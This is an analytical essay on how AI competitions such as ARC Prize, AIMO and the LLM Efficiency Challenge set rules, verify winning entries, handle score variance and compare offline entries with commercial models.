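A contest can also forbid all outside data. This rule was fairly clear when most entrants trained their models from scratch, but downloaded models have made it ambiguous. In *Clarification on "No External Data" Rule and Computing Resources*, a thread on DrivenData's forum, a team asked whether a pre-trained model counts as external data. Counting such models would rule out methods that the team described as standard practice. Exempting them would allow a model trained on much of the web while still banning a small table of extra examples.

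Organisers can instead allow outside data and require entrants to disclose it. Disclosure lets honest entrants see what their rivals use and gives anyone checking an entry a list to start from. It is less effective against cheats. BestPetting could have disclosed its whole data file, and a reader would have seen a column of random-looking identifiers. IOAI's contest for AI developers relies on declarations, including whether a model used any disallowed libraries, which a dishonest developer is unlikely to admit.

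Bans on hand labelling are meant to stop entrants who can see the test items from working out the answers themselves and including them in the entry. Such a ban is difficult to enforce, since a typed answer looks the same in a file as a computed one. DrivenData avoided this problem in TissueNet by never releasing the test images. ARC and AIMO also hide their test questions, so a ban would add little there. An overly broad ban might even do harm, because entrants have good reasons to solve public puzzles by hand when they write solvers or training examples.

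The LLM Efficiency Challenge, an earlier contest in adapting language models, limited how entrants could prepare. Its organisers required entries to be reproducible from the initial model onwards, including the fine-tuning, which is further training of a downloaded model. The fine-tuning had to take less than 24 hours on a single A100 or 4090 graphics processor. Entrants could not use proprietary data or data that broke a service contract.

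NemoSkills could not have met that time limit. R1's solutions averaged around 11,000 tokens if they were about as long as those the team's own model later wrote. Eight passes through 2.2 million solutions of that length come to nearly 200 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 14-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take more than a year and a half on one A100, even at the chip's full theoretical speed.

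A limit like this also makes it harder to hide memorised answers in a model's weights, because the organiser can repeat the training on the entrant's data. If the resulting model is much weaker, the data is incomplete. If it is the same, any memorised answers must be in the data, where a person can look for them. But the 24-hour limit covers only the fine-tuning. An entrant could spend months having a large model write the training examples, and the organiser can seldom prove from an example's text which model wrote it.

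## Open-source duties and checks after the deadline

ARC Prize and the AIMO prizes pay only entrants who publish their work. Publication spreads new methods and lets rivals and researchers look for problems that Kaggle's scoring run cannot detect, such as stored answers like those in the PetFinder.my contest, undeclared training data, or tricks that work only on one particular test.

Some test-specific tricks are harmless. For example, the AIMO program in *Model Capability Dominates* does not stop early when its attempts agree on 0 or 1, and a reader of the code can see that this is a precaution against guesses. Code that returned 52 whenever a problem mentioned a hexagon would be much harder to defend.

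Outsiders still don't have the hidden questions. A reader who finds fifty unexplained five-digit numbers in an AIMO entry can only report them, because checking whether they are the answers requires access to the test files.

Publication can also correct mistaken ideas about why an entry did well. The third-placed entry for ARC Prize's mid-2026 award, "forge", can generate several candidate actions and have an arbiter choose among them. According to ARC Prize, the entry's best run used settings that switched all of this off. Without that information, an outsider might reasonably have credited the arbiter with the result.

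### Code, weights and training data

If an entrant publishes only code, outsiders can see how the program works and spot any answers written into it, but they may not be able to run it. The entry in *Model Capability Dominates* uses gpt-oss-120b exactly as OpenAI released it, so anyone with a large enough graphics processor can download the model and run the program. If the entry had instead used a model that the entrant trained and kept private, outsiders couldn't run the program from the code alone.

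If an entrant also publishes the weights, outsiders can test the program on new questions. A program that relies on stored answers should do badly on them. But nobody can tell from reading billions of weights which problems the model trained on.

To find that out, outsiders need everything required to retrain the model: the starting model, training examples, training code and settings. They can then search the examples for suspicious material, or retrain the model and compare the results. Sakana AI's team in the third AIMO prize released both its model and its training examples, according to Nakago, a team member. The examples include solutions written by stronger models, a fact that readers could not have learned from the weights.

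The Sakana team started from gpt-oss-120b, whose training data OpenAI has not published, so even with this release outsiders can repeat only the team's own training, not OpenAI's. AIMO Prize avoided this problem in its June 2026 contest by allowing only base models whose developers publish their data.

### Licence terms

ARC Prize's terms for 2025 and 2026 set different rules for an entrant's own work and other people's work. Entrants must release their own code and methods under a very permissive licence, such as CC0 or MIT-0. CC0 waives the author's copyright as far as the law allows. MIT-0 lets anyone use, change or sell the code without crediting its author.

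Other people's code in the entry needs only an open-source licence that allows public sharing, and *ARC Prize 2025* gives Apache-2.0 and GPLv3 as examples. Entrants cannot waive rights that belong to somebody else, so requiring CC0 for everything would have ruled out most existing software. Anyone who reuses the entry must still follow the licences of the code it contains. GPLv3, for instance, requires people who distribute a modified program to share its source code under the same licence, so a company could not sell a closed product built on an entry that contains GPLv3 code.

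These terms refer to "code and methods" but do not mention weights or training data. ARC Prize separately requires prize-winning entries to be reproducible. That is hardly possible for a trained model unless the entrant releases the weights or what is needed to produce them, though the weights alone would probably be enough.

AIMO's written terms were broader. For the first progress prize, in 2024, AIMO Prize required teams to publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters. A team that had trained a model on a private collection of problems would have had to release that collection to receive the prize money.

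### MindsAI and the 55.5% score

In 2024 a team called MindsAI got the highest score in ARC Prize, 55.5% on the private puzzles, but was ineligible for a prize because it had chosen not to publish its code. First prize went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5% and released their work.

MindsAI had set the previous record of 33% at the end of 2023. Chollet and colleagues credit the team with pioneering test-time training on these puzzles. Its work inspired many other teams to write their own versions, and the ARChitects also used the technique. The idea spread without MindsAI's 2024 code, but the other teams had to work out the details themselves.

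Chollet and colleagues do not explain MindsAI's decision, but they report that at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding were working on ARC by then. They thought progress prizes would not be enough to make venture-funded startups and large corporate laboratories share their methods. Prizes for leaderboard scores totalled $50,000 that year, and nobody won the grand prize. The organisers said they would redesign the 2025 contest to account for these different incentives.

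From 2025, teams had to publish their solutions before they received their official private scores. In 2024, MindsAI could see its private score on the live leaderboard before deciding whether to publish. In 2025, the live leaderboard showed only semi-private scores, so teams had to decide without knowing where they would finish.

The 2025 prizes for the top three scores were $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000. Suppose a team thinks it is equally likely to finish first, second or third, and would publish its code for at least $12,000. Under the old order, it would publish if it came first and keep its code private if it came second or third. Under the new order, its expected prize is about $13,300, so it publishes, and it cannot take the code back if it then comes third and gets $5,000.

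The new order can also deter a team. If the same team valued its secret at $15,000, it would not publish for an expected $13,300, but under the old order it would have published after coming first. If prize money is the only incentive, the change gains some entries and loses others.

The stronger argument for the change is that a team can no longer get an official private score while keeping its method secret. Chollet and colleagues still describe MindsAI's 55.5% as the state of the art for 2024, even though the team won no prize. For a startup looking for investors, that recognition could easily be worth more than a $25,000 prize. A secretive team can still point to its semi-private score, but that is less impressive.

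MindsAI entered again in 2025, scored 12.64% and took the third prize of $5,000. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, all the winning solutions are open source, so MindsAI published this time, whether because of the new rule or for reasons of its own. Another hopeful sign is that Tufa Labs, which Chollet and colleagues had listed among the well-funded organisations, published its notebook and a written account in 2026 when it won a mid-competition prize, for which ARC Prize had offered $25,000.

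ARC Prize has since made the duty stricter. In March 2026, an early version of its overview said that it expected leading participants to publish "if eligible for a prize". The later wording makes publication a condition of eligibility. The ARC-AGI-2 track page adds that ARC Prize will remove prize-eligible participants from the competition if they do not publish. MindsAI lost only its prize in 2024, but a team in the same position now would also lose its place in the competition. The contest closes on 2 November 2026, so ARC Prize has not yet applied this rule to a final ranking.

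### How the 2026 prize money changed

ARC Prize also changed what it would pay for. Its ARC-AGI-2 page listed $700,000 in prizes in both March and June 2026, but the June version divided the money very differently.

| Prize | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | $425,000 | $75,000 |
| Second | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Third | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Fourth | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Fifth | $5,000 | $25,000 |
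| Sixth, seventh and eighth | none | $20,000, $15,000 and $15,000 |
| Grand Prize for the best written account | none | $275,000 |
| First entry to score at least 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |

In March, ARC Prize said the top score would receive the grand prize because this would be the last year for ARC-AGI-2 in an official Kaggle contest. The first-place money also depended on an interview, meeting the open-source requirements and "solution type", which ARC Prize did not define there. ARC Prize did not explain the new division on its June page.

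The change reduces how much prize money a team can win or lose by luck. Each private score rests on 120 puzzles, so a single puzzle could separate first place from second. That puzzle would have been worth $375,000 in March, but only $25,000 by June. The extra prizes also extend the threat of removal to more teams, because a team that finishes eighth can now claim a prize.

To be considered for the Grand Prize, a team must publish everything and attach it to a written account within seven days of the submission deadline. Judges score the account from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria and average the scores. ARC Prize's 2025 paper award also scored papers from 0 to 5 on six criteria: accuracy, universality, progress, theory (explaining why a method works, not just how), completeness and novelty.

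If the Grand Prize criteria are similar, the highest score will count for fairly little by itself. An entry with 3 for accuracy and 4 for everything else would average about 3.8, beating an entry with 5 for accuracy and 2 for everything else, which would average 2.5. This could reward a method that other researchers can learn from, even if it finished well down the leaderboard. It would also rely much more on the judges' opinions than a count of solved puzzles does.

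### Checking a winning entry

An organiser can do several things before paying a winner, and each is good at finding different problems.

| Check | Problems it can expose | Organisers that document it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the published entry | Missing files, a lucky score, or a published version that differs from the scored one | ARC Prize, LLM Efficiency Challenge |
| Read the code | Stored answers, undeclared files and test-specific tricks | ARC Prize, LLM Efficiency Challenge |
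| Interview the winners | Entrants who cannot explain their own entry | ARC Prize |
| Retrain from the published data | Missing training data, or a model that the stated method could not have produced | LLM Efficiency Challenge |

The organiser first reruns the published version on the hidden questions and compares its score with the original, since there is little point in studying a program that doesn't work. The score should fall if an entrant secretly removed a file of stored answers before publishing. But if the file is still there, the program will look up the same answers and the rerun will appear to confirm the result.

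In its preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize would not score an entry that it could not run "with minimal effort". It also reserved the right to exclude a working agent that it believed had overfitted to the public games.

After the deadline, the organiser can read the code and trace how each answer gets from the model to the output. A reviewer should be suspicious of any file the program reads after it receives a question, particularly if the file's contents are hard to interpret. ARC Prize says its Technical Team reviews prizes, but it does not describe what the team looks for. A thorough review could take days, since an entry may contain thousands of lines of code and the entrant may have written some of them to mislead.

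An interview is quicker. The organiser can ask why the entrant chose a particular model, what they tried without success, and where the training data came from. Someone who had copied the entry or paid for it would probably struggle to say what had been tried without success. But a competent entrant who had hidden some answers in the program could still describe the rest of it truthfully.

ARC Prize made an interview a condition of the first prize in March 2026, though its June prize list does not mention one. It has also published video interviews with the top three scorers of 2025. These help other researchers understand the entries, but they do not necessarily serve as a check on the winners.

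ARC Prize's 2025 paper award had a simpler way to link the explanation to the program. Entrants had to write about an entry in the Kaggle contest and provide its submission ID, so that the judges could find the notebook and its score. Štefánik and colleagues plan something similar for their follow-up contest on the AIMO models, in which every team must submit a technical report of one or two pages after the deadline.

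### Changing the questions

An organiser who suspects that a program has memorised answers can run it on altered questions. Štefánik and colleagues are preparing altered versions of olympiad problems on a large scale to test whether the top AIMO models reason reliably. Their contest is about how models work internally, but the same problems would also be useful for catching cheats.

Each problem has a short program that calculates the right answer from the numbers in the question. One example is a geometry problem about a triangle ABC. The solver finds the length of a certain line segment, writes it as a fraction in lowest terms, and adds the top and bottom numbers. If the sides BC, CA and AB are 10, 12 and 4, the length is 650/497 and the answer is 1,147. If CA is 13 instead, the length is 450/721 and the answer is 1,171.

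A program that had worked out the first answer by sound geometry should solve the second version in the same way, while one that had stored 1,147 would get it wrong. The organisers can produce as many versions as they like, as long as the side lengths they choose preserve the geometry of the original problem.

A wrong answer to an altered question doesn't prove cheating, because the model may have learned a fragile shortcut from legal training data. Štefánik and colleagues report that such changes can systematically mislead leading models, including GPT 5.2 and versions of Qwen and Gemini. The evidence of cheating would be stronger if a program solved nearly every original problem and almost none of the altered ones, and stronger still if it kept giving the original answers to the altered problems.

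### Scores that change from run to run

Random variation makes reruns harder to interpret. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that its author submitted the same AIMO program 21 times. The scores ranged from 34 to 42 out of 50, with an average of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7.

The author also tried telling the model to begin by writing code. The first run scored 41 and looked like an improvement, but two more runs scored 38 and 34. An organiser who had seen only the 41 and then got 34 on a rerun might have suspected that something was missing from the published files, even though they were complete.

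With a standard deviation of 1.7 points, two runs of the same program typically differ by about 2.4 points, and a difference of four or five is no cause for alarm. Most winners are also likely to score lower on the second run, because a winning score usually includes some luck.

Entrants can take advantage of this during the contest. *Model Capability Dominates* estimates that the unchanged program had a 5.6% chance of scoring 42 or more in any one run. An entrant who submitted it 42 times, the total number of submissions the author made, would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one such score. The author therefore advises entrants to use their submissions on "lottery tickets" rather than on rewriting prompts.

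An organiser can reduce the effect of luck by running each entry twice on the private problems and averaging the scores. Suppose an entry solves 36 of 50 problems in both runs, another 8 only in the first, and 2 only in the second. It scores 44 and then 38, for an average of 41. Giving one point for each problem solved twice and half a point for each problem solved once produces the same total, since 36 + 10 × 0.5 = 41.

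If a steadier program scored 42 and 41, it would lose to the erratic program by 44 to 42 on the first run alone but win by 41.5 to 41 on the average of the two runs.

The effect is much larger when hundreds of teams compete. In Nakago's illustration, four of 200 high-variance entries reach 45, so each has roughly a 2% chance of doing so in a single run. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a team's average over two independent runs has only about a 0.2% chance of reaching 45, and the chance that any of the 200 teams manages it is less than one in three. A more reliable program with a higher average would have a much better chance of winning.

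Running an entry twice doesn't help if the organiser keeps the better score, because this can favour an erratic program over one with a higher average. In *Note for our final evaluation*, a discussion on AIcrowd's forum, an entrant asked how a contest would score the top submissions when it reran them with different random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices). The entrant was told that the organisers would take the higher score instead of the average. Suppose a steady program averages 40 with a standard deviation of 1, and an erratic one averages 39 with a standard deviation of 4. The better of two runs will average about 40.6 for the steady program and 41.3 for the erratic one.

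A second five-hour H100 run for every AIMO entry would be expensive, but an organiser could rerun only the entries that teams choose for final scoring. Nakago suggests reducing the variation by letting programs see all the problems at the start, so that the order of the problems would matter less.

### Retraining the winners of the LLM Efficiency Challenge

The LLM Efficiency Challenge, part of the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, went further than most contests in checking how entrants had trained their models. Entrants had to start from an approved open model and fine-tune it within 24 hours. One track was for an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory and the other for a 4090 with 24 GB. The organisers received 225 submissions from 182 registered teams.

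According to the rules on the LLM Efficiency Challenge website, the organisers would ask the top three teams in each track for all the code and data needed to reproduce their models, then repeat the whole process themselves. If they could not reproduce a model within the limits, they would move on to the next team, and they were prepared to declare no winner.

*NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with two rounds. In the first, entrants supplied their weights and the code to run them. The top ten teams in each track could enter the second only if they shared their complete training code. One of the organisers then ran all the training and data-preparation code by hand to confirm the results and look for cheating.

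Saroufim and colleagues report that the top ten solutions they reproduced in both tracks finished training within the limits. Two took about two hours, and most took between 15 and 20. They also say they found no cheating. In their conclusion, they write slightly more cautiously that they "tried to reproduce all the winning entries". They do not give a table of original and reproduced scores, so readers cannot tell how closely the retrained models matched the ones teams had submitted.

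The time limit made this sort of check affordable. At the rental prices Saroufim and colleagues quote, 20 hours cost about $7 on a 4090 and about $20 on an A100. Repeating NemoSkills' training for the second AIMO prize on one A100 would have cost over $13,000 at the same hourly price, not counting the cost of regenerating the training solutions with DeepSeek-R1.

Getting the code to run was harder than paying for the machines. Entrants had to supply a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for building a container, and more than half of these failed to build. Most often, the entrant had named a software package without specifying a version, so when the organisers built the container later, it downloaded a newer version that didn't work with the entrant's code.

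Other Dockerfiles referred to weights or datasets that existed only on the entrant's own computer. Some took so long to compile specialised graphics software that the build timed out. Most entrants had developed their training code without Docker and converted it afterwards, sometimes without testing the result. The LLM Efficiency Challenge organisers put a great deal of effort into repairing submissions, and concluded in their presentation that Docker and pip "are not that reproducible of a combo".

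An offline Kaggle notebook should have fewer of these problems because the entrant attaches its software packages in advance. But this applies only to the program that answers the questions. NemoSkills and NVARC trained their models elsewhere, and Kaggle never had to run that training code.

Some teams had accidentally left passwords or access keys in their files, including keys to their Hugging Face accounts. The organisers had to find and remove these before releasing the submissions.

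Retraining could not enforce every rule. The contest banned training data from ChatGPT, but retraining would reproduce a model that used such data just as well as one that didn't. The organisers asked entrants to respect an "honor system" when obtaining their base models. Entrants had to publish any dataset they created, which at least gave other people a chance to examine it.

Retraining also could not show whether a model was good at anything beyond the familiar tests. The organisers published some of the evaluation tasks at the start and kept others secret until submissions had closed. Some models did well on the open tasks but no better than chance on some of the closed ones. Across the submissions compared, scores on the two sets were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track).

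Saroufim and colleagues suggest that either the entrants had overfitted their models to the open tasks or the two sets of tasks measured different skills. The winners did not have the highest scores on the open tasks, which fits the first explanation, but they won partly because the scoring formula gave the closed tasks two-thirds of the weight. Repeating the training would have reproduced any overfitting.

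## What the offline rule costs compared with open evaluations

ARC Prize's results give some idea of how well offline entrants would have done with commercial models, which no check on the offline entries themselves can show. The foundation has tested online systems alongside its Kaggle contest since 2024. The comparison requires care because online systems can cost far more to run and are tested on different puzzles from the ones that decide the contest.

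### From ARC-AGI-Pub to ARC Prize Verified

In 2024, the online evaluation was a second leaderboard called ARC-AGI-Pub. Entrants could use the internet, call commercial models and spend up to $10,000 on API fees, which ARC Prize paid when it verified a high score.

The programme is now called ARC Prize Verified. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation tests commercial models itself and verifies a few programs that outsiders have built around them. An outsider first posts a result on a community leaderboard, which ARC Prize reviews only lightly. If the foundation's board thinks the result is exceptional, the board may have the program run on the semi-private puzzles.

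The outsider has to supply a Kaggle notebook that finishes within 12 hours, as in the contest, but here the notebook often does little more than start the work. ARC Prize expects competitive programs to do most of their processing on rented computers or through commercial APIs, using accounts it opens with its own credentials. A run may cost up to $10,000. The program must be open source, which ARC Prize defines as making everything needed to run it public, but it may call a closed model.

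With the network open, ARC Prize has to protect the puzzles by other means. Staff read the code to check that it doesn't log sensitive information or call unknown services. Model providers must sign zero-data-retention agreements, promising not to keep the puzzles they receive. Commercial providers must also earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that many customers must build generally useful models, not just ones that are good at ARC puzzles. When ARC Prize tests a model directly, it leaves web search off, because a search could put part of a puzzle on the web.

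These safeguards depend on people carrying them out properly. A reviewer can miss a line of code, and a company can keep a log by mistake. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

### Matching public and semi-private scores

ARC Prize accepts an outsider's score only if the program does about as well on the semi-private puzzles as on the public ones. A program tuned to the public puzzles would probably do much worse on puzzles its author had never seen. The permitted difference is 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. It is smallest for ARC-AGI-2 because the public and semi-private sets are much closer in difficulty there than in the other two versions.

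Three points is a strict limit for sets of 120 puzzles. If a legitimate program has an even chance of solving each puzzle in both sets, luck alone would make its two scores differ by more than three points almost two times in three, so it could easily fail.

One verified program seems to have fallen just outside the limit. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Johan Land reports that his program scored 76.11% on the public puzzles, in a run he did himself, and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 3.2 points. ARC Prize may have been using a different range when it announced the score in February 2026.

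Land suggests that some of the gap came from the security measures. OpenAI's zero-retention mode disabled tool calling, which lets a model use other software. The program that ARC Prize tested therefore differed slightly from the one Land had run on the public puzzles.

Comparing public and semi-private scores also can't reveal whether a model learned both sets of puzzles in training, because its two scores would then match closely. Although a small gap counts in a single program's favour, ARC Prize treats a gap that narrows over the years across many models as a possible sign that the semi-private puzzles have become too familiar.

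### Why no provider receives the private set

Testing a commercial model on a puzzle requires sending the puzzle to the provider's computers, and ARC Prize can't take it back. The foundation therefore reserves the private puzzles for the contest's final ranking and lets only a few trusted parties handle them.

If a provider accidentally trained a model on some private puzzles, an entrant in the offline contest who distilled that model could pick up the answers without knowing it. If only the semi-private puzzles leak, ARC Prize loses a good way to compare systems, but it can still award the prizes fairly.

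ARC Prize can compare offline and online systems directly only on the semi-private puzzles, because only offline programs can safely attempt the private ones. An offline winner's official score comes from the private puzzles, so setting it against a commercial model's score compares results from two different sets of puzzles, although the organisers took care to make the sets about equally hard in ARC-AGI-2.

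### Offline and online scores on the static puzzles

The table gives the main results for the two versions of the benchmark that use static puzzles.

| Date | System | Network | Puzzle set | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The ARChitects | Offline | ARC-AGI-1 private | 53.5% | About $10 a run |
| 2024 | The ARChitects | Offline | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | 56% | About $10 a run |
| 2024 | Jeremy Berman | Online | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | 53.6% | Up to $10,000 a run |
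| 2025 | NVARC | Offline | ARC-AGI-2 private | 24.03% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| 2025 | NVARC | Offline | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 27.64% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Online | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 31% | $0.81 a puzzle |
| 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | Online | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 54% | $31 a puzzle |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Online | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 54.2% | $15.72 a puzzle |
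| February 2026 | Johan Land | Online | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 a puzzle |
| December 2026 | Chen and Frieder | Offline | ARC-AGI-2, probably private | 91.25% | About $0.21 a puzzle, at the 2025 value |

In 2024 the offline rule did not measurably lower the top score. The best prize-winning offline entry scored 53.5% and the best online one 53.6%, and on the semi-private puzzles the offline entry was about two puzzles ahead. This was partly because commercial models were bad at these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that, when asked directly, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 5%. These models had one attempt at each answer and the contest allows two, but a second attempt would hardly have closed such a large gap.

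Entrants could get much more out of a commercial model by building a program around it. Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of small Python programs for each puzzle, running them on the examples, and having the model correct the most promising failures. But the most successful offline entrants used test-time training, which requires access to a model's weights. An entrant who pays per query for a closed model usually can't train it this way, so in 2024 a downloaded model had an advantage that made up for its smaller size.

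In 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 3 points higher than NVARC on the semi-private puzzles without any special program around it, at four times the cost. Poetiq published a program that repeatedly prompts the model for a solution, checks it and asks for improvements. This raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, but each puzzle then cost about 155 times as much as in the offline contest. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 for about $60 a puzzle.

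The organisers expected companies to build general improvements like these into their own models soon. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had already matched Poetiq's score in December 2025, at half the price and without a separate program. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both older versions as "effectively saturated", meaning the best systems had little left to gain on them.

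### The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-2

The offline entrants caught up within the year. ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December, which Gerer (2026) describes in a press release for the winners, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize ahead of 3,542 other teams, with support from Simon Frieder and his Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Austria. Their program used open-source AI and scored 91.25% without internet access. Four teams passed 85%, which no entry had reached in the two previous contests.

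The press release doesn't name the puzzle set. ARC Prize decides this track on the private puzzles, so the score is probably from those. The score of 91.25% also fits a set of 120 puzzles, because it equals 109.5 points and a program can earn half a point for getting one of a puzzle's two test grids right. The people behind the release have an interest in the result, but they have published their code and a paper, so other researchers can examine the method.

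On ARC-AGI-2, the offline rule delayed high scores but did not prevent them. Chen and Frieder scored 18 points higher offline than Land had online, in a contest that closed nine months after ARC Prize announced Land's score. If a run on the Kaggle machine was worth as much as in 2025, their program also cost nearly 190 times less per puzzle than Land's.

Better open-weight models probably account for much of the rise from 24%. Nguyen and Trinh's program, built around Qwen3.8-27B, scored 26.81% on the semi-private puzzles before they improved it, almost the same as NVARC's winning entry a year earlier. NVARC had needed a hundred thousand synthetic puzzles and a lot of specialised training to reach its score, while an entrant in 2026 could get much of that ability by downloading an open-weight model.

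This makes it hard to say what the contest contributed. Alibaba would presumably have released its models without a Kaggle prize. But Nguyen and Trinh reached only 56.67% with a good open-weight model and much careful work, so the last 35 points can't have come just from downloading the right model.

### The milestone winners on ARC-AGI-3

The gap is much wider on ARC-AGI-3, where programs play unfamiliar games. The Decoder reported that every leading commercial model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Offline entrants had until 30 June to compete for the first mid-competition prizes, worth $37,500 in total.

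Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long game soon exceeds the limit. Tufa Labs' first-placed program, The Duck, stays within it by deleting its oldest messages and keeping only its instructions and recent history. About every ten steps, Reki's second-placed program has the model write down what it has learned. It also records which types of object have never reacted to a click, and stops clicking on them for the rest of the level.

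Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that hand-made tools lowered its model's performance, and that the gains came from better base models and from giving the model the game as an image. If that holds generally, offline entrants are at a particular disadvantage, because clever engineering won't fully make up for a weaker model.

ARC Prize's announcement gives no scores for the three winners, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) allows a rough estimate for The Duck, the first milestone winner. The paper describes an offline program called Sarbloh, which reached an official Kaggle score of 16.53 on hidden games, 13.7 times The Duck's score. That would put The Duck at about 1.2. This may not be its score in June, because the paper also compares the two programs on the same machine with a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

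A score of 1.2 is very low, whichever version of The Duck it refers to. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games at a cost of $26,098, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Offline entries improved a lot by the end of the contest, as Sarbloh's score shows. Chen and Frieder came second in this track too, out of 4,923 teams. Gerer puts them 1.40 percentage points behind the winner and 11.86 ahead of NVIDIA's team, NVARC3, but does not give the scores, and the differences alone don't show how close the best offline program came to Astra.

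### How the harness changes a commercial score

Astra's 62.7% is one of two top scores that ARC Prize published for it on the same day. The scores come from different harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and carry out its moves. The Standard harness works the same way for every provider and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817.

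OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

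In his reply, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use.

Offline entrants, by contrast, may build their whole program around ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes Kaggle entries as "purpose-built". The comparison with Astra therefore understates the difference between the underlying models. Astra, a general-purpose commercial model with a plain interface, scored nearly four times as much as Sarbloh, a program designed for these games. The two sets of games may differ in difficulty, but probably not by enough to explain the gap in scores.

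The size of the gap still depends on the harness. Astra beat Sarbloh's 16.53 by about 46 points with the Standard harness and 83 with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter score of 99.9% is closer to what a paying customer could have achieved.

Astra's Standard score fell to 38.6% at ARC Prize's medium reasoning setting, yet the run cost $48,090, almost twice as much as at the maximum setting. ARC Prize explains that the model finished games in fewer moves when it reasoned more, so it needed fewer requests. A spending cap would therefore be a poor way to make the test harder for a powerful model, because it might stop the less capable version first.

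All of these runs also exceeded the $10,000 cap that ARC Prize's own testing policy sets for each semi-private run. According to the leaderboard's notes, only systems below that amount are shown. The cheapest run at medium reasoning or above cost $17,332, and the policy has no exception for it.

### The gap in mathematics

The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad gives a rough idea of the gap in mathematics. Deedy Das claimed that four leading AI models had scored full marks on all six problems. Gerer reports that FM-Pochi-32B, an open model from Frieder's initiative, would have earned a bronze medal. If the name refers to 32 billion parameters, its weights would take up 64 GB at 16 bits each and fit on the H100 that entrants used in the third AIMO prize. Neither result comes from a neutral tester, but the difference between bronze and a perfect score is large enough that a gap would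 remain even if the results were somewhat exaggerated.

The gap looks smaller in the AIMO contests. NemoSkills solved 34 of the 50 private problems in the second contest, and the top score in the third was 46 out of 50. The problems were different, so the rise does not measure progress. But a commercial model could have beaten the top entry in the third contest by at most four problems. AIMO's progress prizes require only a whole-number answer, while the olympiad requires a full proof, and a test of final answers may be too easy to separate the best systems from good ones.

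AIMO uses new problems for each contest, so once a contest is over, its organisers can send the problems to a commercial provider for comparison without compromising the next contest. ARC Prize reused the same hundred private puzzles for years, so each such comparison would have put later contests at risk.

### Self-run models and declared tools

IOAI's 2026 contest for AI developers, the AI Models Track, uses a third design, in which each organisation runs its own model and declares which tools it used.

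This arrangement suits companies with a powerful model they are not ready to release, because the weights stay on the company's computers. The company also pays for the computing, so an organiser with a small budget can include a system that would cost tens of thousands of dollars to test from outside.

Kaggle does the scoring, so a company cannot invent its result. The declaration covers how the company arrived at the solution, which can help readers make fairer comparisons. For example, it should show whether each model searched the web, so readers don't have to guess from the scores. It also puts a named organisation on record. If a former employee later produces logs that contradict the declaration, the company can't claim that it misunderstood what the organisers were asking.

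A declaration can be false, though, and even a true one can leave out something important. Two companies could truthfully declare that their models worked without the internet, even if one ran its model once and submitted the result while the other ran its model fifty times and had an engineer choose the best solution. The second company would have had much more help. The organisers would also have to ask about repeated runs and human selection, and they could still miss kinds of help they hadn't thought of.

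A company can also give a wrong answer honestly, since it may not know everything that its model saw in training.

Organisers could ask for a complete record of the run, but the company would still control what went into the record, so sending an observer would be better. If the model is already on sale, the organisers could repeat the run themselves through its API, which would make the contest something like ARC Prize Verified.

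### Leaving out the strongest systems

The obvious complaint about an offline prize is that it leaves out the systems people most want to know about. At the end of 2025, the best system in the Kaggle ranking, limited to four L4 graphics processors, solved about a quarter of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while publicly available systems could solve more than half for about $16 a puzzle. A government that wants to know how AI might affect its labour market, or what criminals might do with it, needs the higher figure, because the contest's hardware limit doesn't apply outside the contest.

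The complaint is right that an offline score does not measure the best that AI can do, and an organiser who presents it that way misleads people. ARC Prize avoids the problem by running both offline and open evaluations. An organisation that ran only an offline contest would have to keep reminding readers which systems were missing.

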